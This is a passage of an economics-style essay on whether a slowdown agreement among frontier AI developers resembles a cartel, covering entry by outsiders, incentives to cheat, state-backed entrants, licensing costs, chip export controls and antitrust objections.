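A cartel attracts entrants by raising the price. Developers that slow down do not agree on prices, and slowing down may cost them money. OpenAI said that its September pause in training hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. But *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the developers lose money because each must go on spending to keep up, and that an agreement would let them all cut back without fear of being overtaken. Both could be right, since a developer loses customers if it pauses alone but could save on training without that loss if the others pause too. Only a joint slowdown could therefore create the kind of profit that attracts entrants.

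Adding a member to a cartel also reduces the others' share of the profit, whereas a pacing agreement has no fixed profit to divide. The leaders would lose little by inviting a newcomer to sign and might be safer. The main added burden would be monitoring the newcomer. A pacing agreement could therefore be stable with more members than a cartel, provided that each member values the others' restraint.

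Developers may be more tempted to cheat than cartel members, though. A cartel member that undercuts the others makes extra profit until they respond. A developer that secretly kept improving its models could use them to speed up its own research, and its lead might last after the others resumed work. Resuming the race would also be a poor way to punish cheating, because it would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

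Some entrants do not need to earn a profit. A government may pay for a frontier model for military reasons or national prestige, and the Institute of Foundation Models already has state backing. Such entrants could join a frozen industry even if it were no longer profitable, and a price war would not drive them out. Amodei writes that any deal with China must be either verifiable beyond doubt or limited enough that cheating "would not be militarily existential", as NPR quotes him.

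The harm an outsider can do may also depend little on its size. A firm with 1% of the market barely affects a cartel's price. But if five careful developers each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a sixth that ignored the agreement had a 5% chance, the total risk would be about 5.5%. The sixth developer would account for nine-tenths of it, however few customers it had. A cartel can survive with several firms outside it, but a single outsider might defeat the purpose of a pacing agreement. Felstead notes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown that let "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. A count of all frontier developers is therefore less useful than a count of those that are capable, careless and outside the agreement.

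### Licences, chip controls and who benefits from them

Entry barriers could keep the number of developers small. In the free-entry example, the industry has room for ten firms as long as entry costs 100. Once training costs have fallen to 67, a licence costing 33 would keep the number at ten. A year later, when training costs 22, the licence would have to cost 78. To keep offsetting cheaper training, a barrier would have to grow until it made up most of the cost of entry.

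Chip controls restrict what entrants can buy. According to *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specialised supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage. Governments could control chips without any agreement among developers, which avoids the antitrust problem. Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

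Critics object because, by the same arithmetic, if the five incumbents did not have to pay for the licence, each would hold profits worth 100 from a model that anyone could build for 22. The American Conservative compares the pacing proposals with a 1930s plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for the government to help industries form cartels. Swope's rules would have applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. The magazine also recalls that railways lobbied for a rule requiring them to publish their rates, which exposed secret discounts and so discouraged cartel members from undercutting one another. Evaluators with access to every developer could similarly help the leaders watch one another.

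Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, fears that established companies would write the rules and shut everyone else out, Freedom Bunker reports. Exempting small firms might not fully resolve this concern, since start-ups dispute that revenue-based exemptions spare them compliance burdens, according to an article in Lawfare. The American Conservative claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, more than the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute. A smaller developer would need fewer evaluators but might still struggle to pay for them.

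Critics also doubt that developers need relief from antitrust law. The Legal 500 reports that Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Department of Justice, say companies can already work together on safety without an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". This objection is weaker for an agreement to slow down, which the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers much harder to defend than joint safety tests.

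This dispute partly depends on how an entry barrier is defined. If incumbents had to meet the same licensing standards as newcomers, a licence would not be a barrier by Stigler's definition, but it would be by Bain's if it let incumbents keep high profits without attracting entrants. Rules can therefore treat every firm alike and still protect the leaders. They are easier to defend if they also restrict the leaders, for example by making them hold back a model until it passes the same tests. Felstead wants any antitrust exemption to be narrow, with conditions that stop developers from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

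Licensing also binds only firms the licensing government can reach. An American licensing requirement could keep a start-up in California from joining the frontier without stopping a developer in China or the Gulf. If chip controls were weak, licensing would exclude the firms that are easiest to supervise while those hardest to supervise kept entering.
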